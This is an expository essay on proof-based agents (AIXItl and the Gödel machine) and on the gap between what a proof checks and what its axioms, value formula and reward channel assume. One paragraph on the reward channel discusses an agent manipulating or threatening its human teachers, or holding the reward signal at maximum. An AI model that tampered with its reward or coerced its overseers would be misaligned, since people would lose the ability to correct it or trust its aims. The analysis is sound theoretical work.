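# Unchecked axioms and value formulas in agents that act on proofs

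## What a proof guarantees and what it takes for granted

A proof-based agent is a theoretical design for a machine that acts only on statements it can prove. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) describes one such design, AIXItl, which follows the policy with the highest proved value. A policy is a program that maps the history of actions and inputs to the next action, and its value is the reward it can expect to earn. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes another, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. Both agents check their proofs, but not whether the assumptions behind the proofs are true or whether the formula for "value" means what the designer intended.

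### Formal systems, proofs and checkers

A formal system consists of a formal language, a set of axioms and a set of inference rules. The axioms are formulas accepted without proof. An inference rule derives a new formula from established ones. The best-known rule, modus ponens, derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B". Hutter defines a proof as a sequence of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. A theorem is a formula that has a proof.

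Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axiom system for the natural numbers, supplies a small example. Write S(x) for the number after x, so that S(0) is 1 and S(S(0)) is 2. Two of PA's axioms govern addition: x + 0 = x, and x + S(y) = S(x + y). Three lines then prove that 1 + 1 = 2:

1. S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0), from the second axiom, with S(0) for x and 0 for y.
2. S(0) + 0 = S(0), from the first axiom, with S(0) for x.
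3. S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0)), from line 1, after replacing S(0) + 0 by its equal from line 2.

A proof checker is a program that compares each line of such a list with the axioms and rules. This is possible because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains, a formal system must have a mechanical way to decide whether a formula is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly. That holds even for PA, which has infinitely many axioms. Most of them come from a single template, the induction scheme: if a formula holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. Each formula in the language gives one instance, and a program can recognise an instance by its shape. Checking is also fairly fast, since Hutter puts the time at the order of the square of the proof's length.

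This procedure doesn't depend on what "+" or "S" stands for, so two people who disagree about what numbers are can still agree that the three lines above are a proof.

### Consistency, soundness and completeness

Suppose an engineer writes two axioms about a bridge: any lorry under 10 tonnes can cross it, and lorry L weighs 8 tonnes. With a little arithmetic, the system proves that L can cross.

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The engineer's system is consistent and proves that lorry L can cross. If a colleague adds the axiom that L cannot cross, the system becomes inconsistent. The rules of logic then allow a proof of any statement B, because "L can cross" implies "L can cross or B", and that together with "L cannot cross" implies B. The same argument works for any contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every statement in its language.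 If that language can describe policies, the system proves that each policy is both the best and the worst.

Soundness is a stronger requirement than consistency. A system is sound if all its theorems are true under the intended reading. Every sound system is consistent, because one of two contradictory theorems has to be false, but a consistent system may be unsound. If the bridge in fact gives way at 5 tonnes, the engineer's two axioms are still consistent and the proof still passes the checker, but the bridge collapses under the lorry. The standard rules of logic never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so the proof of a false theorem must use at least one false axiom. A proof therefore guarantees that its theorem is true only if the axioms it uses are true.

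A system is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. The engineer's system is incomplete if its language has a name, M, for a second lorry of unknown weight, because neither "M can cross" nor "M cannot cross" follows from the axioms. Someone could fix this by weighing M and adding its weight as an axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the natural numbers with addition but without multiplication, as an example of a complete theory. Completeness alone doesn't make a system good, because an inconsistent system proves every statement and is therefore complete too.

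### Gödel's two incompleteness theorems

In 1930 the logician Kurt Gödel found that for most systems of interest, no list of extra axioms is enough to settle every statement. His first incompleteness theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, applies to any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic. Every such system is incomplete, meaning that some statements in its language can be neither proved nor disproved in it. The theorem applies to PA and to the far stronger set theory in which mathematicians can derive all ordinary mathematics.

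The theorem concerns what one particular system can derive, so it does not show that some truths are beyond all proof. Goodstein's theorem, for example, is that certain sequences of whole numbers all eventually reach 0. It cannot be proved in PA, but Goodstein proved it in 1944 with methods that go beyond PA. One can always add an unprovable truth to a system as a new axiom, but the enlarged system then has unprovable statements of its own. If an agent has a fixed formal system, some policies or rewrites may be as good as they look and still have no proof in that system. Hutter and Schmidhuber both acknowledge this loss.

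Under the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. This limit, too, is relative to the system. Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in 1936, but he used a principle of induction that PA cannot prove, so anyone who relies on his proof has to accept that principle. Even if a system did prove its own consistency, the proof would give no assurance, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that one. Löb's theorem, a later related result, extends the limit from consistency to soundness. It implies that a system can prove "if this system proves A, then A is true" only for statements A that it already proves.

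The second theorem also gives an example of a system that is consistent but unsound. Assume that PA is consistent. Since PA cannot prove the statement "PA is consistent", adding the opposite statement, "PA is inconsistent", as a new axiom creates no contradiction. The new axiom is false, but a program could search the enlarged system forever without finding a contradiction.

### Three questions about a proved formula

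When someone presents a proved formula as a reason to act, we can ask whether the formula follows from the axioms, whether the axioms are true, and whether the formula means what its author intended. Answering the first question is verification, which a proof checker can do. Answering the other two is validation, which involves comparing the formal system with the world or with someone's intention.

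A program can be proved to satisfy a formula and still not do what the programmer wanted. Suppose a programmer wants a program that puts an array a of n numbers in increasing order, and formalises "sorted", that is, translates the informal idea into a formula: for all positions i and j, if i < j then a[i] ≤ a[j]. A program that writes the number i into each cell i satisfies this formula. After it runs, a[i] = i and a[j] = j, so a[i] ≤ a[j] whenever i < j. This proof is correct, but given the exam marks 40, 7 and 19, the program returns 1, 2 and 3, because the formula does not require the output to contain the original numbers.

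The example comes from a University of Washington lecture slide, *Another classic mis-specification*. The formula doesn't require the output to be a permutation of the input, which means the same items in a possibly different order. *Week 9*, a course page on the proof language Lean, defines a correct sort by two independent conditions, order and permutation. Without the order condition, a program that returns its input unchanged would pass.

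The missing condition is easy to get almost right. *Case Study*, part of a tutorial for F*, a programming language with machine-checked proofs, works through a proof of the quicksort algorithm. Its first specification requires the output to be in order and to contain a number exactly when the input does. That rules out the trick with 1, 2 and 3, but still allows a program to turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, because each number in one list still occurs in the other. The tutorial points out this weakness and later repairs it by counting how often each item occurs. Even the repaired version leaves open whether records with equal keys must keep their original order. Some users need that and others don't, and a proof checker cannot determine whether a particular user does.

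The same one-line proof also depends on a hardware axiom that cell i holds i after the program writes i into it. Suppose each cell has 8 bits, so it can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, and larger numbers wrap round, starting again at 0. In an array of 300 cells, cell 255 then holds 255 and cell 256 holds 0. The array is out of order even by the programmer's own weak definition, but the proof still passes the checker. Schmidhuber's sample axiom for a 64-bit instruction pointer excludes this kind of overflow because a person thought to include a condition against it.

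Mathematicians once had less reason to keep the first two questions apart. According to Encyclopedia.com's entry on *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, Euclid's axioms were taken as evident truths, so deducing things from them seemed a direct way to learn new truths. The rise of non-Euclidean geometry upset this view, and many modern thinkers concluded that mathematicians should work out what follows from the axioms and leave aside what, if anything, the axioms are true of. A mathematician can work that way, but an agent that moves lorries across bridges needs its axioms to be true of those bridges.

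Logic has its own example of a formula that doesn't express what it was meant to express, and it concerns the second incompleteness theorem. To express "F is consistent" inside a system F, a logician first needs a formula for "F proves A". Rosser devised a variant in which a proof of A counts only if no proof of the negation of A comes earlier in a fixed numbering of all proofs. If F is consistent, the variant and the ordinary formula are true of exactly the same statements. Yet F can prove that no proof of 0 = 1 counts in Rosser's sense. F contains a proof of 0 ≠ 1, which has some number n, so by definition no proof of 0 = 1 with a number above n counts. The finitely many proofs up to n can be checked within F to confirm that none of them proves 0 = 1. F therefore has a valid proof of a formula that looks like a statement of its own consistency, but this proof is no evidence that F is consistent,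 since an inconsistent F would prove the same formula.

### When no human reads the theorem

Rosser also described the difficulty in general terms, in a passage that the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis used as the epigraph to an early version of *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. He asks anyone who replaces an intuitive idea with a precise definition, "How do you intend to show that they are the same?" and calls the mathematician's intuition "the final authority".

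In ordinary mathematics that authority has many chances to object. A 2007 post on the blog Computational Complexity, *Social Process and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, summarises the paper's account of how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. If the result matters enough, they pass the proof around, check it repeatedly, and accept it if it survives. The blogger also wonders about proofs in the literature that nobody reads. In the version of the paper published in 1979, De Millo and colleagues doubted that proofs about programs would ever play the same part, partly because specifying what many real programs should do is so complex. Their doubt concerns the third question at least as much as the first.

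A proof-based agent acts without these readers. In AIXItl, the proved claims feed directly into the choice of the next action. In the Gödel machine, the routine that recognises the decisive theorem also hands control to the new code, if there is time left to switch. An engineer who read "L can cross" might remember the crack in the bridge, but the designer of a proof-based agent has to remember it before the machine starts, while choosing the axioms and writing the formula.

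A loose definition is more likely to do harm when a search finds the program. A programmer writing a sorting program knows what it is for, so a loose definition often does no harm. For example, the quicksort in the F* tutorial keeps duplicates, although the first specification would have let it drop them. A search that keeps any program that provably satisfies the formula selects by the formula alone. A program that writes the numbers 1 to n satisfies the weak definition of "sorted" as well as quicksort does, and it is much shorter.

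Schmidhuber's machine can extend a proof only through a handful of fixed instructions, none of which can insert an incorrect theorem, and he is right that this amounts to "trivializing proof verification". The remaining problems are in the premises. Hutter notes that someone must specify a formal system, with its axioms and rules, before his construction can run. Schmidhuber's theorem that every rewrite is optimal holds for whatever utility function the designer supplies, and it assumes that the axioms are consistent. Consistent axioms can still be false, as an engineer's axioms about a bridge might be.

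## AIXItl: following the policy with the highest proved value

### From AIXI to a computable agent

AIXItl is a computable substitute for AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run. Both work in cycles. In cycle k the agent outputs an action and receives an input, which consists of an observation and a number called the reward. AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it considers every environment that a program could simulate. It discards the programs that would have produced a different history and gives each remaining program q the weight 2^−ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, so a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8. AIXI then takes the action with the highest weighted total of future reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents AIXI as the upper bound on machine intelligence, measured as expected reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more.

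No program can carry out this calculation, because there are infinitely many environment programs and some of them run forever without producing an output. Hutter thought that a program could at least converge on AIXI's action, though nobody could tell when it had done so. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proved that no program can do even this for exact AIXI. Convergence is possible for an agent that only has to achieve a value within some small margin ε of the best, as *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) also describes.

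Hutter's first attempt at a computable version averages only over environment programs of limited length and running time. It plans by brute force, working through every sequence of actions and inputs up to the horizon, the last cycle whose reward counts. With two actions, two inputs and ten cycles to plan, there are 4^10 sequences, or about a million. Hutter drops this version because it is superior only to other brute-force planners, and a brute-force chess program with a reasonable time limit plays very badly.

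Hutter therefore restricts the policies instead. AIXItl runs policy programs of at most l bits for up to t steps each per cycle, and takes the action that the best one proposes. The programs may plan by any method. Finding the best one is difficult because the value of a policy is about as hard to compute as AIXI's action. So he has each program estimate its own value, and admits only programs with a proof that they never overestimate it.

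### Value claims and the formula VA(p)

In each cycle k, a policy program p reads the history h and prints a value claim w_k and an action y_k. Hutter calls p an extended program because an ordinary policy prints only the action. The history contains the actions that AIXItl took, which may differ from those that p proposed, so w_k is a claim about the reward p would earn if it took over in cycle k.

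The correct value, against which VA(p) measures the claim, is

V_k(p, h) = Σ_q 2^−ℓ(q) · (r_k + … + r_m)

The sum runs over all environment programs q that reproduce h, and r_k to r_m are the rewards p would receive from q between cycle k and the horizon m. Because the value is a weighted sum over possible environments, it can differ from what p would earn in the agent's actual environment, even when calculated exactly.

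VA(p), short for "valid approximation", is the condition that p never claims more than this value:

VA(p) ≡ ∀k ∀h ∀w₁y₁…w_k y_k : p(h) = w₁y₁…w_k y_k ⇒ w_k ≤ V_k(p, h)

Hutter writes out the history and the indices of V in full, but the content is the same. From left to right, the symbols mean:

- **VA(p) ≡**: "p is a valid approximation" is an abbreviation for the rest of the line.
- **∀k ∀h**: the rest holds for every cycle k and every history h of k − 1 actions and inputs, including histories that will never occur.
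- **∀w₁y₁…w_k y_k**: it also holds for every list with one claim and one action per cycle.
- **p(h) = w₁y₁…w_k y_k**: p prints exactly this list when it reads h.
- **⇒**: if the left side is true, so is the right side. A program that never prints anything satisfies the formula, because the left side is never true.
- **w_k ≤ V_k(p, h)**: the latest claim is no higher than the value.

The condition dates from an early statement of the theory, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which explains that "no policy is allowed to claim that it is better than it actually is".

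The formula has "≤" rather than "=" because a finite calculation can establish lower bounds on V but usually can't establish V itself. Suppose a program has so far found two environment programs that reproduce the history, one of 3 bits and one of 5. If p would collect a total reward of 4 in the first and 8 in the second, then V is at least 4/8 + 8/32 = 0.75. This bound holds as long as rewards are never negative, because any environment found later can only add to the sum. Running the calculation longer gives a higher bound. Hutter points out that a proof may also establish a high lower bound without running the short, slow environment programs that contribute most to V.

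### The nine steps

Besides l and t, AIXItl has a third limit, the proof budget l_P, which is the greatest length of proof that it examines. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Write down every binary string of length l_P and read each one as a possible proof. Whenever a string proves VA(p) for some program p, keep p.
2. Remove the programs longer than l bits.
3. Put a timer on each remaining program. If it hasn't printed a claim and an action after t steps in some cycle, stop it and enter a claim of 0 and an arbitrary action.
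4. Set the cycle counter k to 1.
5. Run every remaining program on the history so far, continuing from where it stopped in the previous cycle.
6. Select the program with the highest claim w_k.
7. Output the action that this program proposes.
8. Receive the next input from the environment.
9. Add 1 to k and go back to step 5.

Steps 1 to 3 happen once, before the agent receives any input. After that, the agent only runs the surviving programs and compares their claims.

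The timer in step 3 assumes that no reward is negative. If the program is heading for a total of −3, a claim of 0 is an overclaim. Katayama (2018), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, observes that AIXItl needs this restriction while AIXI does not, and that it is easy to meet. One way is to add a constant to every reward. Katayama also notes that Hutter does not specify how the programs should calculate with real numbers, a problem that is resolved if all rewards are fractions.

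### What Theorem 14 guarantees

Hutter's main result about the algorithm, Theorem 14, is that AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program p that has at most l bits, needs at most t steps per cycle, and has a proof of VA(p) within the proof budget.

The set-up time is of the order l_P² · 2^l_P, because there are 2^l_P strings to check and each check takes time of the order l_P². The time per cycle is of the order 2^l · t, because there are roughly 2^l programs and each may use t steps. With l = 20 and l_P = 100, ignoring constant factors, each cycle involves about a million programs, which is manageable, but the set-up takes about 10^34 steps, or some 400 million years on a computer that performs 10^18 steps per second. A useful proof would need far more than 100 bits, which hold only twelve characters of ordinary text.

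Hutter calls a program "effectively at least as intelligent" as another if its value claim is at least as high in every cycle and after every history. Theorem 14 then follows directly, because AIXItl adopts the highest claim among the admitted programs. Hutter also defines an ordering by the value V itself, but the theorem compares only claims, and a program with a higher claim need not have a higher value.

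Three programs show the difference. The numbers are for a single cycle, and we assume that A and B also satisfy VA in all other cycles and histories.

| Program | Value V | Claim w | Proof of VA(p) within the budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | yes | admitted, but not followed |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | followed |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | no | removed in step 1 |

Program C claims 0.9 but has a value of 0.1, so VA(C) is false and a sound formal system contains no proof of it. Without the filter, the agent would follow C, for an expected value of 0.1. With the filter, it follows B, for an expected value of 0.5, although A would give 0.6. The agent doesn't choose A because A's claim is too low and the agent has no other information about A's value. The filter also depends on the axioms. If a false axiom allowed a proof of VA(C), the agent would follow C.

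More computing time can correct A's claim. A version of A that spends more steps adding up environments might claim 0.55, and AIXItl would then follow it instead of B. Hutter uses this idea to argue that provable claims can come as close as desired to the best possible value. He expects AIXItl to approach AIXI "in some sense" as all three limits grow. Leike disagrees, and describes a prior under which no program passes the filter, however large the limits are.

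If the proofs are right, the program that AIXItl follows in a given cycle has at least the value it claims. But that value assumes that the same program stays in control until the horizon, and AIXItl chooses again in every cycle. Suppose that in the next cycle B still has a value of 0.5 but claims only 0.1, A claims nothing, and a fourth program has a value of 0.2 and claims 0.2. AIXItl switches to the fourth program and gives up 0.3 in value. Every claim satisfied VA, which doesn't require a program to maintain its claim from one cycle to the next.

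### What the designer supplies

AIXItl learns from its inputs in the sense that each new input rules out some environments. But other parts of the calculation are fixed before the first cycle, and no step tests them:

| Input from the designer | What it determines |
|---|---|
| Logic | which strings count as formulas, and which steps a proof may take |
| Axioms | which formulas a proof may use without justification |
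| The formula VA | what a program must satisfy to be admitted |
| Reference machine | how long each environment program is |
| Prior | how much weight an environment of a given length has |
| Horizon | which future rewards count |
| Reward channel | which numbers the agent treats as rewards |

The designer also restricts what the agent can do or consider by choosing the sets of possible actions and inputs and the limits l, t and l_P. Hutter expects the sets to introduce no bias if they are simple enough, for instance all strings of length 2^16.

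The loop returns from step 9 to step 5, never to step 1, so no observation can remove a program from the list or change an axiom, even if an admitted program has earned far less than its claim in a thousand successive cycles. The agent couldn't easily recognise such a failure anyway, because VA(p) limits the claim by a weighted sum over many environments, and low rewards in one environment don't contradict the claim.

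The axioms cover less here than in the example of the bridge and the lorry, because VA(p) is a statement about programs and numbers. Hutter requires only a system that can express facts about proofs and Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and Leike's restatement of the algorithm uses PA. A designer who stays with PA has little reason to fear a false axiom. The prior, the observations and the rewards, rather than the axioms, link the agent to the physical world.

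#### The reference machine and the prior

The prior weights each environment program by its length, which depends on the programming language. The prior therefore depends on which reference machine is chosen to run the programs. Hutter wrote that AIXI depends on this choice "slightly". Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, concluded that the choice matters much more, and gave two constructions to support this.

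In their first construction, the agent chooses action 0 or 1 in each cycle and has a horizon of m cycles. They design a reference machine on which every environment program begins with m extra bits. If the k-th bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's k-th action for the opposite one before passing it to the rest of the program. Every combination of extra bits has the same weight, so for each environment in which an action helps, there is an equally weighted one in which the opposite action helps. All policies therefore have the same value, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

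The second construction lets whoever chooses the prior make AIXI follow any computable policy. The prior assigns a large weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows this policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. If values run from 0 to 1 and the construction's parameter is 0.1, any deviation has an expected value of at most 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. AIXI therefore keeps to the policy as long as the policy's expected value is above 0.1. Experience never corrects the belief that deviations are punished, because the normal environment and the punishing one produce the same inputs until the agent deviates.

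The choice of reference machine matters more for an agent than for a predictor, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a mistaken belief about an untried action can last forever. A program that predicts the weather sees tomorrow's weather whatever it predicted, and a different reference machine changes its total number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter conclude that no similar guarantee can hold for AIXI. These priors are artificial, and nobody would choose one by accident in exactly this form, but they still show that not every universal prior will do. Leike notes that AIXItl inherits both problems, and he calls its formal system "another point of failure".

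#### The horizon and the reward channel

In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter (2000) describes the horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice in his model. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 1 immediately and another earns 10 in the fifth cycle. An agent with a horizon of three cycles prefers the first, and one with a horizon of five prefers the second. Each preference follows from its own definition of value, so a proof can't settle which horizon is right. Hutter considers a horizon that grows with the agent's age, because people of age k seldom plan more than about k years ahead, but he is uneasy about building in any such limit. A very distant horizon also has a drawback, because it gives weight to rewards in a future the agent has had little chance to learn about.

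The reward channel connects the formula with what the designer wants. V adds up numbers that arrive as part of the input, and its definition doesn't include the task they were meant to reward. Hutter acknowledges that a sufficiently intelligent agent might increase its rewards by manipulating or threatening its human teachers, or by interfering with the reward signal directly. He thinks AIXI would probably resist such interference because it is unlikely to help AIXI survive in the long term. That is a weak general assurance, because survival matters to AIXI only as a means to more reward before the horizon. An agent that could safely hold the signal at its maximum would have no reason to stop.

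Defining value as a sum of rewards is a choice. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises AIXI to other utility functions, which assign a number to a whole history and need not use a reward signal. The function must meet a continuity condition to ensure that a best policy exists. Many functions with very different consequences meet this condition, so the designer still has to choose one.

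### Checking claims cycle by cycle

Hutter also considers a version that doesn't require VA(p) to be proved in advance. Instead, the program checks in every cycle that its current claim is no higher than its value. It can do this by writing a proof for that case, or by calculating the claim in a way that makes the inequality obvious, as in the sum of 0.75 above. If it can't justify a claim, it claims 0.

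This version requires less to be proved, because a cycle-by-cycle check covers only the history that occurred. VA(p) covers every possible history, so a single overclaim after a history that never occurs excludes a program. A modified program C, for example, would look for a justification of 0.9, fail to find one, and claim 0. It could then stay in the list harmlessly, and might later make a high claim that it can justify. The disadvantage is that the program has to find its justification within the t steps of each cycle, while proofs made in advance use none of that time.

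This version requires the same trust as the original, because a proof that 0.9 ≤ V for today's history uses the same logic and axioms as a proof of VA(C). V also has the same definition, with the same reference machine, prior, horizon and rewards. If a false axiom implies that C's value is 0.9, the check accepts that claim in the same cycle that C makes it. The check also can't detect that V measures the wrong thing, because it only confirms statements about V.

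Hutter treats the cycle-by-cycle check as a special case of the original method. He argues that a program that justifies each of its claims satisfies VA(p), and that one can easily prove this by examining how the program works. This is plausible for programs that obtain their claims by adding up environments, but less clear for a program that searches for proofs in the same formal system. The obvious argument that such a program's claims are never too high assumes that whatever the system proves about them is true, and by Löb's theorem a system cannot in general prove this about itself.

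### The limitations that Hutter lists

Hutter names four limitations of AIXItl, one of which is its computation time. He accepts the factor of 2^l in the time per cycle as a known drawback of methods that try every program. He also concedes that the set-up time is much larger than the running time over any reasonable number of cycles.

Another limitation is that AIXItl surpasses only programs that can justify their actions with high value claims. A program might find good actions quickly but need an unreasonably long time to show that they are good, as program A does in the example. Hutter doubts that complex policies can find good actions without some process of justification, but he admits that this process may not translate into an estimate of V. A human chess player, for example, may have sound reasons for a move without being able to express them as a bound on expected reward over all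 computable environments.

AIXItl may also change programs at a bad moment. Each program has to be able to continue what another began, which Hutter compares to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through. A policy might steer the environment into a situation that only it can handle, so no other program can replace it until the episode ends. Hutter expects little trouble where episodes are independent, since a better program can then take over between them.

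Finally, VA(p) may be true but have no proof, or none within the proof budget. For example, if a program's value and claim are both 0.8 but the shortest proof of VA(p) is one bit longer than l_P, step 1 removes the program along with program C. The algorithm can't distinguish a false claim from a correct one that lacks a short enough proof.

Apart from the computation required, all of these limitations concern good programs that AIXItl fails to admit or to use well. None involves a program that passes the filter but shouldn't. The list includes axioms too weak to prove a true VA(p), but not false axioms or a VA that fails to express what the designer meant. It also omits the reference machine, the prior, the horizon and the reward channel. Hutter discusses the machine, the horizon and the manipulation of rewards elsewhere in the paper, but as features of AIXI or of intelligent agents in general.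 He doesn't connect them with the proofs, although each can change which claims are provable and which program the agent follows.

Leike's more basic objection is that AIXItl is "needlessly complicated" as a computable version of AIXI, since one could approximate AIXI directly and stop when the computing time runs out. Such an agent would need no axioms or formula VA, but its designer would still have to choose a reference machine, a prior, a horizon and a source of rewards.

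## The Gödel machine: rewriting code when a proof says it pays

### A program that can replace itself

The Gödel machine searches for proofs for as long as it runs, rather than only once as AIXItl does, and it may rewrite its own search routine. Schmidhuber developed the design in several versions between 2003 and 2006, aiming to let the machine modify all of its software.

The machine works in cycles from 1 to T, the end of its life. In each cycle the hardware performs one elementary operation on the machine's state s, a string of bits that holds the contents of its memory and registers. Some parts of s have names:

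- **time**: the number of the current cycle, which only the hardware can write.
- **x** and **y**: the latest input from the environment and the machine's output.
- **p**: the software.
- **proof**: the list of theorems that the machine is currently building.
- **switchprog**: a candidate rewrite, which is a program that may overwrite any part of p.
- **switchbit**: a single bit, 0 at first. Setting it to 1 starts switchprog.

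The initial software divides its time between a policy, which computes outputs from inputs, and a proof searcher, which looks for a rewrite together with a proof that the rewrite would increase expected utility. The policy can be any existing problem solver. Schmidhuber mentions AIXItl as an example.

The proof searcher tests proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs, whereas AIXItl reads every string as a possible proof. Testing techniques is often much faster, because a short program can write a very long proof if most of the proof's lines follow a pattern. Each technique has a probability, for example 1/8 for a technique of 3 bits, and receives at most that share of the search time. Techniques can also read the machine's current state, so a proof can use inputs that arrived after the machine started.

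### The target theorem

The machine runs switchprog only after it has proved a target theorem, which has the form

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

Here t₁ is a cycle in the near future, Env(t₁) is the state of the environment in that cycle, and ⊕ means "with this bit set to the given value". The function u assigns a utility to each combination of machine state and environment. The left side is the utility of switching at t₁, and the right side is the utility of continuing with p unchanged.

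The designer chooses u. A typical choice, in the form given by Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, is the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[r(time) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

The symbol r(τ) stands for the reward in cycle τ. E_μ is an average over possible futures, weighted by a probability distribution μ that the axioms describe.

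Continuing with p includes continuing the proof search, which may lead to a better rewrite later. Suppose the machine has 1,000,000 cycles left and its policy earns a reward of 1 every 100 cycles. A candidate rewrite would take 1,200 cycles to install a policy that earns 2 every 100 cycles. Switching would earn 998,800 × 2/100 = 19,976, while the old policy would earn 10,000. This comparison doesn't prove the target theorem, because it leaves out what the machine might gain by waiting for a better rewrite.

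Suppose the machine can also prove that no policy earns more than 2 every 100 cycles, and that the searcher needs at least 5,000 cycles to produce another rewrite. Waiting is then worth at most 50 for the first 5,000 cycles and 19,900 for the rest, or 19,950 in total. Since 19,976 is greater, the target theorem follows. As Schmidhuber points out, the machine only needs to determine which side is higher, so it never has to calculate the exact value of waiting.

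### Who guarantees the axioms

The proof relies on facts about how long the installation takes and what each policy earns. The machine derives them from a formal system, A, which is stored in p. Schmidhuber divides its axioms into six groups:

| Group | What the axioms describe | Who guarantees that they are true |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | how each part of s changes from one cycle to the next | the designer, who relies on the chip's maker |
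| Reward | the costs of computing and acting, the value of certain inputs, and how these add up | the designer, who has to measure the costs but can stipulate the rest |
| Environment | how inputs may depend on earlier outputs | the designer, from knowledge of the world |
| Uncertainty and arithmetic | numbers, probability, statistics and strings | mathematicians |
| Initial state | the contents of s in cycle 1, including the software | whoever loads the software and compares it with the axioms |
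| Utility | the function u | nobody, because it is a definition; only the designer can tell whether it expresses the intended goal |

A sample hardware axiom describes the instruction pointer, the register that holds the address of the next instruction. In the 2009 version, a 64-bit pointer increases by 1 in each cycle if no jump is due and its value n is below 2^64 − 1. Leaving out the limit on n would make the axiom stronger but false, because the pointer can't hold 2^64. In the 2003 version, the pointer advances by 64 and n must be below 2^58. This limit is stricter than necessary, since a 64-bit pointer can advance by 64 from any value up to 2^64 − 65. The stricter axiom is still true, but it doesn't let the machine prove anything about larger values.

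The environment axioms involve a similar choice. A cautious designer might assume only that inputs follow some unknown probability distribution that a program could compute. A bolder one might assume that the current input always reveals the complete state of the environment, which is false for a robot whose camera can't see behind a door. Schmidhuber correctly observes that all such assumptions are "perfectly formalizable", but the machine cannot test whether they are true. Stronger assumptions allow it to prove that more rewrites are beneficial, but they are also more likely to be wrong.

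The axioms of ordinary mathematics are the safest group, but theorems about the future use probabilities from μ, and so depend on the environment axioms. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine proves that after a certain state, a particular input pattern has a probability above 0.998 in at least one of the next 15,597 cycles. If μ is wrong, the pattern may be rare.

The initial-state axioms are the easiest to check, since someone can compare them with the memory bit by bit. Schmidhuber argues that they can fully describe the software even though they are part of it, because a program can contain a routine that prints the whole program.

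One practical suggestion in the 2003 version is to add useful theorems about the proof searcher's performance to the initial axioms, so that the machine doesn't have to spend time proving them. But if one of these theorems were wrong, the machine would start with a false axiom.

### Six instructions for building a proof

A proof technique can change the proof, switchprog and switchbit only through six instructions:

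1. **get-axiom(n)** adds the n-th axiom to the proof.
2. **apply-rule(k, m, n)** applies the k-th inference rule to theorems m and n and adds the result. If the rule doesn't apply, the machine stops the proof technique.
3. **delete-theorem(m)** removes a theorem from the current proof to free memory.
4. **set-switchprog(m, n)** turns bits m to n of the technique's working memory into the candidate rewrite.
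5. **state2theorem(m, n)** reads bits m to n of the state and adds their contents to the proof as a theorem.
6. **check()** tests whether the last theorem is a target theorem. If it is, and enough time remains before t₁, the instruction sets switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to switchprog. Nothing can stop the transfer once switchbit is 1.

The apply-rule instruction excludes incorrect inferences because it adds a line only when a rule produces it. The get-axiom instruction adds the n-th axiom, if there is one, without checking whether it is true, and apply-rule then treats a false axiom exactly like a true one.

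The instruction state2theorem lets the machine use its experience in a proof by adding theorems about its own state. If bits 6 to 9 of the state are 1001 in cycle 7,775,555, it can add the theorem s₆:₉(7775555) = 1001. Schmidhuber accepts such theorems without a derivation because the computation has already shown them to be true. The reading must be reliable, so state2theorem first checks whether the requested bits will stay the same long enough to be read. The instruction pointer, for example, changes while the machine is reading it. Even a correct reading establishes only what is in memory, so if a faulty sensor reports an empty tank as full, the theorem is true only as a statement about the sensor's report.

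An observation can add a theorem to a proof but can't remove an axiom. If the axioms imply that a certain bit is 0 and state2theorem reads it as 1, the proof contains a contradiction, and none of the six instructions determines which statement to reject. Deleting a theorem doesn't help, because the machine can derive it again from the same axioms.

### What the Global Optimality Theorem guarantees

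Schmidhuber's main result, the Global Optimality Theorem, takes u and A as given. It assumes that a formula can express the utility function u and that A is consistent. Under these assumptions, any rewrite that the machine carries out after proving a target theorem is globally optimal, by which he means that starting the rewrite now has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative.

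The machine can either run the current switchprog or continue searching. The second option includes every rewrite that the searcher might find later. If one of them were worth waiting for, Schmidhuber argues, the machine couldn't prove that switching now is better. A target theorem therefore rules out all these alternatives at once, and the machine can't get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

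"Global" refers only to alternatives that the current searcher could produce. A far better policy adds nothing to the value of waiting if the searcher would never find it.

If A is sound and proves that switching is better, then switching is better. But Schmidhuber's theorem assumes only that A is consistent, and a consistent system can have a false axiom. The machine may therefore prove a target theorem that is false.

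### A false overflow axiom

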